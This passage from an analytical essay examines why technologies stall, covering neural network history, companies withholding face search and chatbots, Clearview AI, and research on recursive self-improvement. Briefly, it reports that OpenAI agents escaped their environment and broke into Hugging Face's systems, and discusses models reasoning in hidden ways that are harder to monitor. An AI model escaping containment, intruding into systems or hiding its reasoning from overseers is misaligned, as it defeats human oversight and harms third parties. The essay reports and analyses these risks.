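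CIFAR provided less money than many laboratories spend, but its funding dealt with two of the obstacles in the models of scientific credit. CIFAR could act as an outside funder because it did not need the approval of AI researchers who had lost interest in neural networks. It also brought a scattered group together, so a student who got a network to work had colleagues who would notice. Hinton was the champion. Bruno Olshausen, a member of the programme, says in *Meet the Man Google Hired to Make AI a Reality* (2014) that members thought, "If Geoff is listening, I've got to listen too."

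These researchers had other support besides CIFAR's. Canada's national science funding council had also paid for Hinton's work, and most of the senior members had university posts. But a secure salary does not pay for students or conferences, and the CIFAR programme covered some of those costs.

In 2012 Hinton and two students, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, entered the ImageNet contest, in which programs had five guesses to identify the object in each photograph. Their network, later known as AlexNet, missed the right answer 15.3% of the time, while the next best entry missed it 26.2% of the time. Google bought the three researchers' start-up in March 2013. In 2017 the Canadian government gave CIFAR $125 million for a national AI strategy, according to The Logic. That was fifty times the sum CIFAR had set aside for the 2004 programme. Companies later built much larger networks, including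 the language models behind chatbots.

### Were computers simply too slow?

Hooker blames most of the delay on hardware. She coined the term *hardware lottery* for cases where a research idea wins because it suits the available machines and software, not because it is better than the alternatives. A conventional processor is good at running complicated instructions one after another. Neural networks mostly need huge numbers of simple multiplications, which a machine can do at the same time. On this work, a conventional processor spends much of its time waiting for numbers to arrive from memory.

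In the 1980s and 1990s engineers built specialized computers that could run many operations at once, but Hooker notes that most of them favoured the logic programs of symbolic AI. There were too few customers to pay for chips designed for neural networks. LISP and Prolog, the programming languages AI students had to learn, also suited symbolic AI.

Graphics cards finally supplied the kind of computing neural networks needed. Manufacturers had developed them for video games and films, which also need many simple calculations at once. In the 2000s, researchers began to train neural networks on them. In 2012 Google used 16,000 conventional processor cores to train a network that learned to recognise cats, and a year later another team did the same task with two cores and four graphics cards.

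A rough calculation shows how much the hardware mattered. In the discussion of Liu's essay, one reader estimates that training TD-Gammon, the backgammon program, took about 2 × 10¹³ operations. Training AlexNet took five or six days on two graphics cards, or about 5 × 10¹⁷ operations if the cards together managed about a trillion useful operations a second. The fastest computers of 1970 did perhaps ten million operations a second. For about 1990, the table uses about ten billion a second for the largest general-purpose computers, a figure implied by a 1987 estimate by the neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski.

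| Year and machine | Operations per second | Time to train TD-Gammon | Time to train AlexNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1970, fastest computers | 10 million | 23 days | About 1,600 years |
| About 1990, largest computers | 10 billion | 33 minutes | About a year and a half |
| 2012, two graphics cards | 1 trillion | 20 seconds | 5–6 days |

These times assume that each machine had enough memory to run at full speed, which favors the older ones. Someone in 1970 who knew about backpropagation could still have trained a small network, but only by taking over one of the world's most expensive computers for weeks, and nobody could have trained AlexNet. Another reader in the same discussion, a computer engineer, doubts that small networks would have been worth using, because short conventional programs did most industrial jobs with far less memory.

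Hardware therefore explains the 2012 result well and the years before 1986 less well. The hardware and social explanations also partly overlap, because ARPA decided who got computers in the 1960s, and symbolic AI's popularity gave engineers a reason to build machines for it. But the most important change was the falling price of transistors, and nobody in AI controlled how quickly it fell.

### How much of the delay was social?

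Sejnowski also estimated that the cost of computing had fallen tenfold every five years. At that rate, a laboratory with ten times the budget could afford any given calculation five years earlier. A $1 million ARPA grant in place of a $50,000 ONR grant would have put the same calculations within reach six or seven years earlier. A larger group of researchers might also have noticed backpropagation sooner. Social causes could plausibly account for up to ten of the seventeen years between the 1969 book and the 1986 revival.

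The delay from 1986 to 2012 is harder to divide between social and technical causes. If the largest computers kept pace with Sejnowski's trend, they reached a trillion operations a second in about 1997, so a government that badly wanted the 2012 result could have had the computing power fifteen years early. It would also have needed more than a million labelled photographs, which the ImageNet team later collected from the web, and the many small improvements in training that researchers found in the 2000s. Better funding would have sped up some of this work. A fair guess is that social causes delayed the result by five to ten years.

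The two delays can't simply be added together, because a revival in 1976 would still have had to wait for faster machines. Social causes therefore account for perhaps five to ten of the 43 years from the book to AlexNet, and technical limits for most of the rest. This is a judgement based on rough figures, and someone who thinks a large field would have designed its own chips in the 1980s could reasonably double the estimate for social causes.

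The neural network stall also does poorly on the fourth test, whether work resumed without a technical breakthrough. A change in funding restarted some work in 2004, but only among a few dozen people. Most researchers came back after backpropagation in 1986 and AlexNet in 2012, when they could see that the networks worked.

### What kept the line alive

Disapproval reduced the number of people working on neural networks but never came close to stopping them all. If each of the twelve researchers Olazaran names had independently had a 90% chance of giving up during the 1970s, there would still have been a 72% chance that at least one carried on. They also worked in several countries, so no single funder could have ended the research.

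Members of the CIFAR programme thought that the success of deep learning, the current name for work on networks with many layers, was inevitable but came sooner because of Hinton and the programme. They were not neutral, but other evidence supports their view that it was inevitable. Dan Cireșan and colleagues in Switzerland, who were outside the Canadian programme, were training deep networks on graphics cards by 2010. If CIFAR had refused Hinton in 2004, someone else would probably have produced a result like AlexNet within a few years.

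A stall like this one can therefore last for decades while the work isn't producing useful results, and end within a year or two once it does. By 2012 a few dozen committed people, with about half a million dollars a year from one modest funder, had the methods ready. They did not have to persuade anyone in AI to build the machines they needed, because video game players had already paid for them.

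## Face search and chatbots: companies that held back to protect their reputations

Companies now do much of the research on neural networks, and some have built AI products that they decided not to release. Google and Facebook each developed a tool that could name a stranger from a photograph, and Google had a capable chatbot before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. In each case a smaller company released a similar product first. Research continued and only the releases were delayed, but these cases show how long caution lasts when only some companies are cautious.

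### Fear of harm and fear of blame

Concern for reputation lies between a social cause and deliberate restraint. A company that withholds a product because it could hurt people is practising restraint. If it mainly fears bad headlines, the cause is social, even though the headlines would probably be about people getting hurt. Executives can sincerely hold both motives, but they have an obvious reason to talk about preventing harm.

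A company's actions are better evidence of whether it fears harm or blame. If it fears harm, it should be cautious before a scandal as well as after one, and it should avoid harmful uses that the public would never hear about. A company that fears blame may relax once a competitor has released the same thing and taken most of the criticism, but a company that cares about harm may also relax then, if it decides that its own version will do little extra damage.

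### The face search engines that Google and Facebook kept back

Google's caution about face search followed a scandal over Buzz, a social network it launched in February 2010 that by default showed the public whom its users emailed most. ITPro's *Google keeping face recognition under wraps over privacy criticisms* reports that Eric Schmidt, then Google's chief executive, said the company was holding back its face recognition technology in response to criticism of how it had handled privacy.

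In May 2011 Schmidt told a conference, speaking of face recognition, "We actually built that technology and we withheld it." Simpson (2011), in *Should you believe what Eric Schmidt says, or what Google does?*, quotes him raising a concern about harm, that people could use it in a "very bad way as well as a very good way". Earlier that month, according to IAPP's *Schmidt* (2011), he had also raised a concern about Google's business, that popularising the technology might lead governments to pass broad laws with unintended consequences.

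By July Google had bought a face recognition company, Pittsburgh Pattern Recognition. Simpson, a privacy campaigner, took this as a sign that Google's leaders didn't care about privacy. The purchase doesn't prove that, because face recognition has milder uses, such as sorting a person's own photographs. But Google evidently had not given up on the technology.

Google's system may also not have been very good. According to the Star Tribune, Schmidt told a Minnesota audience later that year that it had a 50% chance of identifying someone from a front-on picture if at least 13 photographs of the person were online. The start-up Clearview AI later claimed an accuracy of about 99%. The two figures may not measure the same thing, but technical limits could explain part of the wait.

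Facebook had a working face-recognition prototype by 2017. The New York Times journalist Kashmir Hill, who wrote a book about face search, watched a video of its engineers testing a smartphone fixed to the brim of a baseball cap. When the wearer looked at somebody, the phone called out that person's name. IAPP reports that in 2021 Andrew Bosworth, now the company's chief technology officer, told an internal meeting that such technology was "hugely controversial" and that the company needed to debate it with the public.

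Both companies also had a legal reason to wait. Since 2008 Illinois has required companies to get a person's consent before using their faceprint, or pay $5,000. Facebook paid $650 million to settle a lawsuit there over a much milder feature, which suggested names for people in users' photographs. At $5,000 per person, a company that searched the faces of a million Illinois residents without consent could owe $5 billion. That risk is a stronger deterrent to a company that has the money than to a start-up that could never pay.

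### Clearview AI

Neither Google nor Facebook could stop anyone else from building a face search engine. In 2016 a Russian app was already identifying strangers from photographs, and Fortune (2016) reported that men were using it to track women. Clearview's technical founder, Hoan Ton-That, had made Facebook quizzes and an app that put Donald Trump's hair on people in photographs. By about 2017 he was looking into face recognition. Researchers had shared good algorithms online, and people had posted billions of pictures of themselves. Clearview downloaded the pictures without asking and made them searchable.

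Hill said in Fresh Air's *Exposing the secretive company at the forefront of facial recognition technology* that people first assumed Clearview had made a technical breakthrough. She concluded that it had instead done what others would not, which she calls "ethical arbitrage". This resembles the unilateralist's curse, because the company with the fewest doubts made the decision for everyone.

Hill told Hendrix (2023), in *Your Face Belongs to Us*, that Clearview's founders first approached hotels, property companies and billionaires, without the police in mind. A security executive at a property company, who had worked for the New York Police Department, introduced them to former colleagues there. Clearview gave officers free trials, often asking only for an email address, and the officers told other departments. Officers used the software in real cases years before Clearview submitted its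 algorithm to the government's standards institute for testing.

Hill revealed the company's existence in January 2020. Within weeks, hackers had stolen its client list, which included 2,200 law enforcement agencies as well as Walmart and the National Basketball Association, according to Fortune (2020). The database held billions of photographs then and 30 billion by 2023. Vlačihová's *60 miliard tváří* has since put it at 60 billion. One person can appear in many of these photographs; a search for Hill's face returned about 160.

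The legal penalties have restricted Clearview but not closed it. Privacy regulators in Europe, Canada and Australia found that it had broken their laws. By September 2023 it had paid none of the fines, but it had stopped doing business in Europe. To settle an American Civil Liberties Union lawsuit in Illinois, it agreed not to sell its database to private companies or individuals. The Dutch authorities later fined it €30.5 million, according to Pinsent Masons.

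Britain's privacy regulator fined Clearview £7.5 million in May 2022, but a tribunal then ruled that British data protection law did not apply. A higher tribunal reversed this in October 2025. RPC's *US-based Clearview AI is caught by the reach of UK data protection* explains that the higher tribunal left the lower one to decide whether the fine should stand. Clearview got permission to appeal that December. *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring* (Burt, 2026) reports that the company was still contesting the fine in October 2026, when it argued that an order to delete data could end its business.

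In the United States, Clearview has kept its main customers. Immigration and Customs Enforcement was still paying for its services in July 2026, as Cushing and Masnick note on the blog Techdirt. In September, Clearview was testing a tool that adds possible addresses, employers and associates to a face match, according to Lacsina's *This AI can search the web and piece together your life*. The technology also has uses that few people would object to. Hill describes a federal officer who used it to find a child abuser who appeared in the background of a stranger's Instagram photograph.

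### Meta's second attempt

By 2023 PimEyes, a website developed by two Polish hackers, was offering face searches to the public, and many industry observers expected the large companies to follow. Allyn (2023), in *Why Silicon Valley hasn't released face search engines*, compared face search with chatbots, which big companies had kept in their laboratories until OpenAI released one.

Meta, Facebook's parent company, has come close to releasing face recognition for its smart glasses. In June 2026, WIRED found code for a feature called NameTag in the glasses' app. *Meta's smart glasses face-recognition plans may be further along than you realize* (Horne, 2026) reports that the main components had been there since January. Meta had not switched the feature on and said it was only exploring the idea. It removed the code soon after the story appeared, by which time the app was on 50 million phones,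 according to *Meta pulled facial recognition code from its smart glasses app* (Constantin, 2026). Meta prepared the feature without announcing it and withdrew it after bad publicity, which suggests that it feared blame more than harm.

### Why Google did not release a chatbot

In 2017 Google researchers published the transformer, the neural network design behind today's language models. Google unveiled a chatbot called LaMDA in May 2021 but did not release it to the general public. People have suggested that Google was protecting its reputation, its search revenue, or the public.

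The best evidence that concern for reputation held a company back comes from a Google staff meeting in December 2022, just after ChatGPT appeared. Employees had protested against some of Google's earlier projects, but this time they asked whether the company had missed an opportunity. Jeff Dean, the head of AI, answered that Google had much more "reputational risk" than a small start-up and so had to move "more conservatively", according to a CNBC report quoted in Slashdot's *Google Execs Warn Company's Reputation Could Suffer If It Moves Too Fast*. Gizmodo adds that Dean and the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, feared that a chatbot's mistakes would damage trust in Google's other products.

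Google's co-founder Sergey Brin gave a similar explanation three years later, saying in Stanford eCorner's *Sergey Brin (Google & Alphabet)* (2025) that the company was "too scared to bring it to people because chatbots say dumb things". That is more a fear of embarrassment than of danger. His recollection is less likely to be self-serving because it makes Google look timid, and it agrees with what Dean told employees at the time.

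James Manyika, a senior vice president at Google, told a conference in December 2022 that these technologies came with "an extraordinary range of risks and challenges" (Curry, 2022, *Google SVP Cautions Against Launching AI Products Too Quickly*). But within about two months of ChatGPT's release, Google had told one of its AI teams to prioritise a response (Fortune, 2023). It demonstrated its own chatbot, Bard, in February 2023, and the demonstration went badly. Google is unlikely to have solved the problem of false answers in that time, so if safety was its reason for waiting, competition very quickly outweighed it. The head of its search business, Liz Reid, later told staff that "occasional problems" would not stop the company from adding AI to search (Search Engine Land, *Head of Google Search*).

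The revenue explanation is harder to test. Google earns much of its money from ads beside search results, and people who get an answer from a chatbot may not need to search. After ChatGPT appeared, TechRadar's *In the wake of ChatGPT, Google is worried it's behind the times* quoted a Morgan Stanley analyst who described a fear that language models would take some of Google's market share. This shows that Google had a business to protect, but not that it withheld LaMDA for that reason. When Brin explained the delay, he did not mention search revenue.

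Google's sudden change of mind is consistent with both motives, protecting its reputation and protecting its search business. Once OpenAI had released a chatbot, Google could no longer protect search by withholding its own, and it was less likely to take all the blame for a chatbot's mistakes. The available evidence most directly supports reputation as the motive, though internal forecasts from 2020 to 2022 might show whether executives expected a chatbot to reduce advertising income.

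### Did researchers look down on bigger models?

Brin also says that Google underinvested in language models and did not take the transformer seriously enough. One explanation is that researchers prized new ideas and gave little credit for making an existing model bigger, while OpenAI ignored these priorities and gained a lead. This would be a social cause of the kind Kitcher's credit model describes.

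Some of what Google's leaders have said is consistent with this. Brin calls OpenAI's decision to pursue the transformer "a super smart insight" and notes that some of the people who did it, such as Ilya Sutskever, had come from Google. According to Fortune (2017), Schmidt admitted that he had once thought machine learning wouldn't scale and had underestimated what simple algorithms could do. But Schmidt was describing a mistaken technical judgement and Brin was describing a bad investment decision, and neither said that researchers looked down on the work.

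Academics also had a practical reason to prefer new ideas. At the same event as Brin, Stanford's dean of engineering, Jennifer Widom, said that universities have far less computing power than companies, so her colleagues look for ways to do more with less. A researcher who can't afford to train a large model may work on a clever small one without thinking poorly of large ones.

Brin himself thinks people exaggerate the importance of scaling. He told the Stanford students that better algorithms had contributed more than added computing power over the past decade. He thinks scaling gets more attention because data centres are easy to see and because OpenAI and Anthropic published research on how models improve as they grow. If he is right, researchers had good reason to value new ideas, and OpenAI benefited from one of them, the transformer. Google also valued computing power, and had been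 designing its own AI chips for roughly a decade.

The claim about status is therefore plausible but poorly supported. A fair test would be whether conference referees before 2022 treated papers that enlarged existing models worse than papers that proposed new designs. Even if the referees were biased, they could not have held back scaling for long, because OpenAI had its own money.

### Why the large companies copied only one of the products

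The delays were very different in length:

| | Face search | Chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| A large company had a working version | Google, by May 2011 | Google, by May 2021 |
| A smaller company's version spread | Clearview AI, by 2019 | ChatGPT, from November 2022 |
| Delay | About eight years | About a year and a half |
| What large companies did next | Meta had still not released a version in June 2026, more than six years after Clearview became public | Google demonstrated Bard within three months |

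The length of the face search delay depends on what counts as the same product. It was five years if we count to the Russian app, but only about two if we count from Facebook's prototype, which was probably closer to what Clearview sold. The chatbot delay could be as long as five years if we count from the transformer, but in 2017 the transformer was a design in a research paper, and Google would still have had to build a good chatbot with it.

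Competition probably explains most of the difference in how the large companies responded. ChatGPT threatened Google's main business, while Clearview sold to police departments and took no important customers from Google or Facebook. ChatGPT was also immediately popular, which made it safer for other companies to release a chatbot. The lawsuits and hostile press that Clearview attracted may have made large companies more cautious about face search. Their caution has kept face search out of the most widely used apps and glasses, but thousands of police departments have used Clearview.

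Google could respond to ChatGPT quickly because it had never stopped doing the research and still had the experts, chips and data centres. In November 2025 analysts praised its Gemini 3 model, and in December OpenAI declared an internal "code red" to improve ChatGPT, according to Fortune (2025).

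## Whether social forces now hold back any dangerous AI research

Social forces can offer much protection from dangerous AI only if they slow research as well as product releases. A good test is work on AI that improves AI, called *recursive self-improvement*. One system designs a better one, which designs a better one still, and capabilities might grow faster than people can understand or control them. Most of the field treated this as a fringe idea for about fifty years, so if social forces could keep any dangerous AI research small, this was a likely candidate.

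### From fringe idea to research programme

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good wrote that an "ultraintelligent machine" could design even better machines, and that the result would be an "intelligence explosion". *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) traces what came next. In 2001 and 2007 Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote about "seed AI", which would get better at improving itself as well as at its tasks. Jürgen Schmidhuber worked out a strict mathematical version, the Gödel machine, which can rewrite any part of its own code, but only after proving that the change is beneficial.

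Most academic AI researchers avoided talk of an intelligence explosion. The computer scientist Vincent Conitzer writes in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026) that the AI winters had given the field a reputation for promising too much, so its members preferred rigorous results to predictions. At a 2017 meeting in Asilomar, Conitzer found it comically forward when a stranger sat down and opened the conversation by asking when the intelligence explosion would happen.

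The subject was therefore disreputable, but it probably stayed small for a technical reason. No program of the time could do an AI researcher's job, so there was little to work on except theory. Interest grew after language models became able to write code and run experiments. Because that was a technical change, self-improving AI, like neural networks, is a weak example of socially stalled research on the fourth question, whether work resumed without a breakthrough.

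Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, measured the growth of research on recursive self-improvement by searching a large preprint server for papers with that term or a close variant in the title or abstract. They found 20 papers from before 2026 and 153 from 1 January to 17 October 2026. Of the 153, only 16 were from the first half of the year, while 51 were from September and 55 from the first 17 days of October.

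Some of this growth is relabelling. Of the 114 studies that Chen and colleagues examined in full, 90 described their own systems as recursively self-improving, but only 26 of those claimed that the procedure for making improvements had itself improved. Four of the 26 tested that claim by starting the earlier and later versions of the procedure from the same system, giving them the same budget, and comparing the successors they produced. In one robotics study, the system went through 123 rounds of changes that kept passing its own tests, but the robot never completed the task it was meant to learn.

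Relabelling, which also happened in nanotechnology, makes the paper count a poor measure of progress. The count is still decent evidence about status, because researchers are unlikely to put a phrase in their titles if it will embarrass them.

Conferences and companies have also taken up the automation of AI research. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports that ICML, one of the largest machine learning conferences, planned a workshop on it for 2026. The paper also reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has made automating scientific discovery one of the company's main priorities, with a plan to build automated researchers that improve AI further. Conitzer lists four newer companies in the area: Recursive, Ricursive Intelligence, Mirendil and Discovery Loop.

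### How much AI research AI already does

*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) summarises Anthropic's account of the change as a series of stages. Before 2023, people wrote all the code. Then chatbots helped them, then agents wrote code on their own, and now agents delegate work to other agents. In the last stage, which nobody has reached, agents would design and train their own successors.

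*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) collects figures from the companies:

- Anthropic's researchers estimated that the model Claude Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive. The paper warns that this is probably too high.
- In a comparison of decisions about AI research, the same model beat human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026. Claude models released in 2025 had managed 50%.
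- OpenAI reported in July 2026 that running its own coding models took up 100 times as large a share of its research computing as six months earlier.

The OpenAI figure is less dramatic than it sounds, because a share that grew a hundredfold must have started at 1% or less. It also measures computing, which nobody can convert directly into a share of the research. Still, a company that multiplies its use of a tool that quickly has presumably found it useful. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) describes agents working on training models, speeding up code for graphics chips and discovering new algorithms, but adds that their effect on the efficiency of frontier research remains unclear.

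Research on self-improving AI has not stalled, whatever such AI turns out to be capable of. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which states that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. Companies that need investors have a reason to exaggerate how close they are, but their employees have less reason to do so. The signatories want the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing this automation.

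### A direction that cost kept small

Some AI research is neglected for ordinary reasons, even though social forces seem to have stalled it. Today's reasoning models usually write out their steps before they answer, and people can read those steps to look for signs of deception or sabotage. Researchers can instead design a model that passes numbers from one internal step to the next without writing anything down, which would make it harder to supervise.

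Such designs have attracted much less work than ordinary language models, and slow training is enough to explain why, even without social disapproval. When a model learns from written text, all the text is available from the start, so the chips can process many words at once. But if each step depends on an internal result that the model hasn't computed yet, training has to go one step at a time. This is another example of Hooker's hardware lottery.

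The cost of these special designs no longer offers much protection, because ordinary models are acquiring some of the same ability. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. Wang and colleagues (2026) found in the OpenAI study *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* that this ability closely tracks improvements in pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. Companies pay for better pretraining anyway, so they get more hidden reasoning without funding it separately.

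### What AI researchers say and what they do

Field and colleagues interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025, mostly from frontier labs and universities. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. That 80% share can't be generalized to the whole field, because the team had invited 182 people and recruited many of them through papers and workshops on related subjects.

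A much larger survey by University College London suggests that most researchers worry more about other things. According to Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, the survey reached more than 4,000 researchers in over 90 countries, and only 3% were most worried about out-of-control AI threatening human existence. That worry did not make the top ten. The two surveys' results are compatible, because someone who worries most about misinformation may still think that self-improving AI is dangerous.

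Researchers may also want AI to slow down even if they don't think it will kill everyone. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey in which more than half of respondents favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development.

None of these results shows that anyone avoids the work. The people who signed *Pacing the Frontier* worked at the companies whose pace worried them. A few people do leave, such as Jacob Coxon, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic. He resigned from Anthropic in 2026 and, as Conitzer recounts, accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". But one resignation does little to stop a project that many others are willing to continue.

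A more useful survey would ask researchers about their own behaviour. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) did this for military AI, asking machine learning researchers what they would do if their organisation began research on lethal autonomous weapons, surveillance or logistics. Nobody seems to have published an equivalent survey on self-improving AI.

There is still some stigma around discussing an intelligence explosion, mostly in universities. A researcher at a frontier lab told Field and colleagues that academics feel they can't talk about it for fear of losing funding, and a PhD student said that anyone who raised it risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Interviewees at AI companies said their leaders encouraged such conversations.

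This stigma applies to predicting an intelligence explosion, but hardly at all to building the parts of one. A student can train a better coding agent without mentioning Good, and the paper will look like ordinary engineering. The stigma may discourage people from studying the danger more than from creating it. Conitzer saw possible signs of this in October 2026, in a working group that had to list the conditions under which self-improvement would be acceptable. Members' suggestions ranged from fixing software vulnerabilities to ensuring that the AI did not take over most of the universe with space probes. Conitzer concluded that they were imagining quite different outcomes and that nobody has a clear framework for thinking about the question. That may be because academics have neglected it or because it is very hard.

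### Why worried researchers carry on

Conitzer uses game theory to explain why companies might go ahead with something they consider dangerous. Suppose two companies each decide whether to start recursive self-improvement. A company that starts gains 1, and each project causes expected damage *r* to both companies.

If the damage adds up and *r* is 3/4, each company does better by starting, whatever the other does. Starting alone gives it 1/4 instead of 0. If its rival has already started, joining gives it −1/2 instead of −3/4. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because both start and end up with −1/2, when each would have had 0 if neither had started. If *r* is 3/2, starting is a mistake even for a company that cares only about itself.

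The second result changes if two projects are no more dangerous than one. This might be true if such systems either always escape control or never do, and nobody knows which. With *r* still at 3/2, a company whose rival has started gets −1/2 by joining in and −3/2 by staying out, so it joins. If its rival has not started, it gets 0 by staying out and −1/2 by starting, so it stays out. The outcome is therefore stable if both companies hold back or if both go ahead. Conitzer compares them to neighbours in a house that may be extremely flammable, where if one is going to light candles anyway, the other might as well enjoy some too.

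In this version, each company's choice depends on what it expects the other to do. Such expectations helped keep climate scientists away from geoengineering, but AI companies expect their rivals to carry on, so they have a reason to do the same. The model is very simple, but it fits the complaint in *Pacing the Frontier* that each company and country faces intense pressure not to slow down alone.

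### AI projects that organisations gave up

In *To Build or Not to Build?*, Chappidi and Singh (2026) investigated why organisations abandon AI projects. They identified six kinds of reason from about 160 academic papers, press reports and other sources, then looked for real cases in two places.

Chappidi and Singh used a public database of AI incidents and controversies with 2,109 entries, 91 of which involved an abandoned system. Organisations had dropped 85% of these systems after deployment, so they provide little evidence about earlier decisions. To learn about those decisions, Chappidi and Singh surveyed people who commission, build or monitor AI systems. The 28 usable responses described 12 abandoned projects, nearly all of which ended before deployment or while developers were retraining the model. An organisation could give several reasons for dropping one project.

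| Reason for abandonment | 91 public cases | 12 projects from the survey |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical concerns | 81 | 3 |
| Objections or feedback from the public, users, staff or others | 45–48 | 6 |
| Law and regulation | 37–38 | 1 |
| Technical problems during development | 23–26 | 11 |
| Priorities, leadership and other organisational matters | 3–10 | 8 |
| Lack of money, computing, time or expertise | 4 | 6 |

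The ranges are there because the paper's text and its summary table differ slightly. The columns differ partly because of where the cases came from, since a database of controversies will naturally be full of ethical complaints. Twelve projects are also too few to give reliable proportions, and Chappidi and Singh recruited their respondents through professional networks. Even so, the survey suggests that someone who learned about abandoned AI projects only from the news would greatly overestimate how often they were abandoned for ethical reasons.

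Stated reasons can also mislead. Critics said Alpaca, a Stanford language model, spread misinformation, but when Stanford withdrew it, the university's public statement mentioned only the cost of maintaining it. The respondents also described five projects they thought their organisations should have dropped but had not. In one, the respondent had warned that the system would make things up, but the client wanted AI anyway.

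Most of these projects were applications, such as a chatbot for people applying for public assistance, so they are not evidence that dangerous capability research has stalled. One organisation did try to build its own language model to compete with industry, but it gave up for technical, organisational and financial reasons. It could still get the technology it wanted from someone else, and found it cheaper or easier to outsource the work.

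Many of the abandoned projects could also come back, as respondents said their organisations might return to them if they had more time or staff. Chappidi and Singh excluded many cases from the public database because the systems had never been fully abandoned. Uber, for example, suspended its self-driving cars in Tempe, Arizona, but kept running them in Pittsburgh.

### How AI compares with the earlier cases

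Self-improving AI differs from the older stalled technologies in almost every condition that kept them small.

| Condition | Earlier cases | Self-improving AI in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Independent funders | Only governments wanted radiological weapons, and two British ministries deferred to the same expert | Several rival frontier labs, plus start-ups founded for the purpose |
| Profit along the way | Mechanosynthesis had nothing to sell for decades | Coding agents earn money long before any system can build its successor |
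| Cost of entry | Geoengineering papers were cheap, but experiments needed many approvals | Very low for a small demonstration, enormous at the frontier |
| Standing of the critics | Leading climate scientists disapproved of the work and mostly did not do it | Some leading AI researchers are alarmed, but many of them do the work |
| Visibility | Balloon flights needed the consent of people nearby | Companies can run experiments on their own computers without telling anyone |

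How long a stall could last depends mostly on the number of funders. Field and colleagues counted five frontier labs in 2025: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. The four newer companies bring the total to nine. If each of the nine independently had an 80% chance of giving up the work in a given year, the restart formula implies an 87% chance that at least one would continue. They are not fully independent, but they influence one another mainly through competition, which makes giving up less likely.

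Conitzer tried the simplest experiment available to an ordinary user, asking an AI to train the largest language model it could. The AI trained a small model from scratch after a single request, then improved it when asked. The result was far weaker than the AI that made it, mostly because an ordinary user gets so little computing power. So although anyone can now experiment with using AI to train AI, only a rich organisation can apply the idea to a frontier model.

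Critics of self-improving AI have plenty of prestige. Ilya Sutskever, who helped build AlexNet, endorsed *Pacing the Frontier*. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, has warned that "a genuine loss of control event is entirely possible", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). But the signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* want tools for pacing the research and are not asking colleagues to shun the people who do it. Axios also reports that the Trump administration considers slowing down dangerous because it does not expect China to pause.

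Secrecy would make disapproval harder to apply, because outsiders can't shame a company for work they don't know about. Of the 20 interviewees who gave Field and colleagues a clear answer, half expected labs to keep models that can do AI research for internal use, and a fifth expected a public release. A taboo on self-improvement would also be hard to define. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* notes that people use the term for anything from a model correcting its own answer to a model conducting research, and a taboo on all of that would forbid much of ordinary AI research.

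Maas reached a similar conclusion in 2022. The essay *Paths Untaken* names several features that seem to have helped countries or institutions hold back from a technology on their own:

- The technology took a long time to build, with an uncertain payoff and no profitable uses along the way.
- A single institution had strong control of the whole line of work.
- The public disliked it.

Maas thought that all of these were absent or weaker in AI. The first two judgements still look right, but the public has become much more wary. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) compares five national polls from 2026, in which 55% to 77% of American adults said that AI was moving too fast or should slow down. The questions differed, so the range is only a rough guide. Public disapproval may not have much effect, though, because a company doesn't need local consent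 to have one model train another.

How quickly others catch up is another measure of how much one company's caution would achieve. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Sebastian Raschka (2026) used benchmark scores to estimate how far models that anyone can download lag behind closed ones. On 3 December 2026 the best downloadable model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. That lag is far shorter than the delays in releasing chatbots and face search.

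The three-month figure may understate the delay a pause would cause, because it leaves out the stronger models that companies keep to themselves. Followers can also learn from a leader's products by training on their answers (distillation), so they might slow down too if the leaders stopped releasing models. But if only one leader stopped, the others would still provide models to copy.

### Where a stall could still happen

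The best argument that social forces might yet slow AI is that a few companies control most of the computing power. Field and colleagues heard in 11 of their 25 interviews that computing power could limit the automation of research. If those companies lost interest in a research direction, outsiders could keep writing papers about it but could not try it at full scale. Soviet biology was an extreme case of this because it had a single patron.

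This makes a stall at the frontier easier to imagine than the number of papers suggests. The leaders of a few companies would have to change their minds, perhaps after an accident. Axios reports that OpenAI paused parts of its frontier development after its agents escaped their intended environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Such a pause looks more like deliberate restraint than indifference. The barrier could also fall if someone found a cheaper method, and Conitzer points out that AI systems might find one.

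A shortage of money could stall some research even if nobody disapproved of it. The PHLX index of chip stocks lost a quarter of its value over October and November 2026, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month...* (2026). Falling share prices don't necessarily reduce research budgets, but frontier labs depend heavily on investors. A start-up founder told Field and colleagues in 2025 that the labs "need to raise another $20 billion every year". If investors refused, the labs would have to choose what to cut.

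If cash ran short, AI companies would probably first cut work that is expensive and far from producing revenue, such as unusual model designs that run badly on today's chips. They would be less likely to cut research on automating AI research, because it promises to save money. One former frontier-lab researcher estimated that $100,000 of computing might replace $1 million in researchers' salaries. That was a guess, but a company that believed anything close to it would have more reason to automate when cash was short. Start-ups that have only self-improvement to offer would be at greater risk, though the larger labs could hire their staff if they failed.

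## Attempts to create such forces on purpose

If fashion and neglect are not holding back dangerous AI research, people worried about it could try to make it unfashionable. But a stall created on purpose is a form of deliberate restraint, because its aim is to prevent harm, even though it works through status and money instead of law.

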